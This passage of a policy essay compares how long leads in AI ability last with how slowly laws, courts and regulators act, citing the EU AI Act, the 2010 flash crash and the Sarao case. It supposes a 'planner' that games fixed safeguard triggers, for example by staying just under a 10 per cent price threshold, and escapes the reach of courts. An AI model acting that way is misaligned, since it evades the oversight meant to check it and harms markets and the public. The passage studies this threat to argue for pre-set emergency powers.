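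Release dates can even make the wrong company appear to be ahead. Suppose one developer finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while a second finishes an equally good model in April and releases it in June. The second appears to lead by a month, although the first had the ability three months earlier. The release date matters to customers, but for anyone worried about a planner inside the first company, the relevant date is January, when the model was finished.

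An index of general ability is a rough guide to the danger. A planner with an average overall score might still be ahead in one crucial skill, such as persuasion or breaking into computers. GPT-4, by contrast, led the index for nearly a year without coming close to dominating anything, because even the best model of 2023 could do little on its own. The length of a lead shows how long others have to catch up, but not what the leader can do in that time.

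### How fast institutions can act

New laws take far longer to pass than a typical lead lasts. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, with most of its rules due to apply later. At seven weeks per leader, the best model would change about 24 times in that period. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still debating the act, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had not covered. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, nearly 25 years after the first nuclear test, and five countries had tested a bomb by then.

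Institutions can act much faster when they have already prepared a response. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures stopped trading in them for five seconds. Prices in that market stabilised and then began to recover. Regulators approved new trading pauses for individual shares about five weeks later and published their full report on the crash after nearly five months.

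Prosecutors took almost five years to charge anyone over the crash of May 2010. In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, at the request of the United States. He had placed large orders he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders and their algorithms into moving prices in his favour. He later pleaded guilty. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash, but he had used the method for years and continued long after it.

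Sarao never crossed the kind of threshold the model describes. The markets he had misled kept working, and a court could order him to give up his profits. The law was very slow, but it could still undo part of what he had gained. A five-year investigation would be useless against a planner that used its first profits to put itself beyond the reach of any court.

Automatic safeguards avoid the delay, but somebody has to choose the trigger beforehand. If an exchange pauses trading whenever a price moves 10 per cent in five minutes, a planner can move it 9 per cent without triggering the pause. It might also trigger a pause deliberately when being unable to trade would hurt its rivals. Nobody can set a trigger for a kind of attack they have not imagined.

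Officials with emergency powers can deal with surprises better than a fixed rule can, and can still act within days. In September 2008, British and American regulators banned the short selling of financial shares within a week of the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. They could do so because legislators had given them the authority years before. Similar authority over AI would let an official order a developer to shut down a system during an investigation. The official would sometimes be wrong, and a shutdown could cost the developer a lot of money, so developers would need a quick way to appeal. Without emergency powers already in place, officials who recognised the danger on day 10 of the model would have one week to obtain them.
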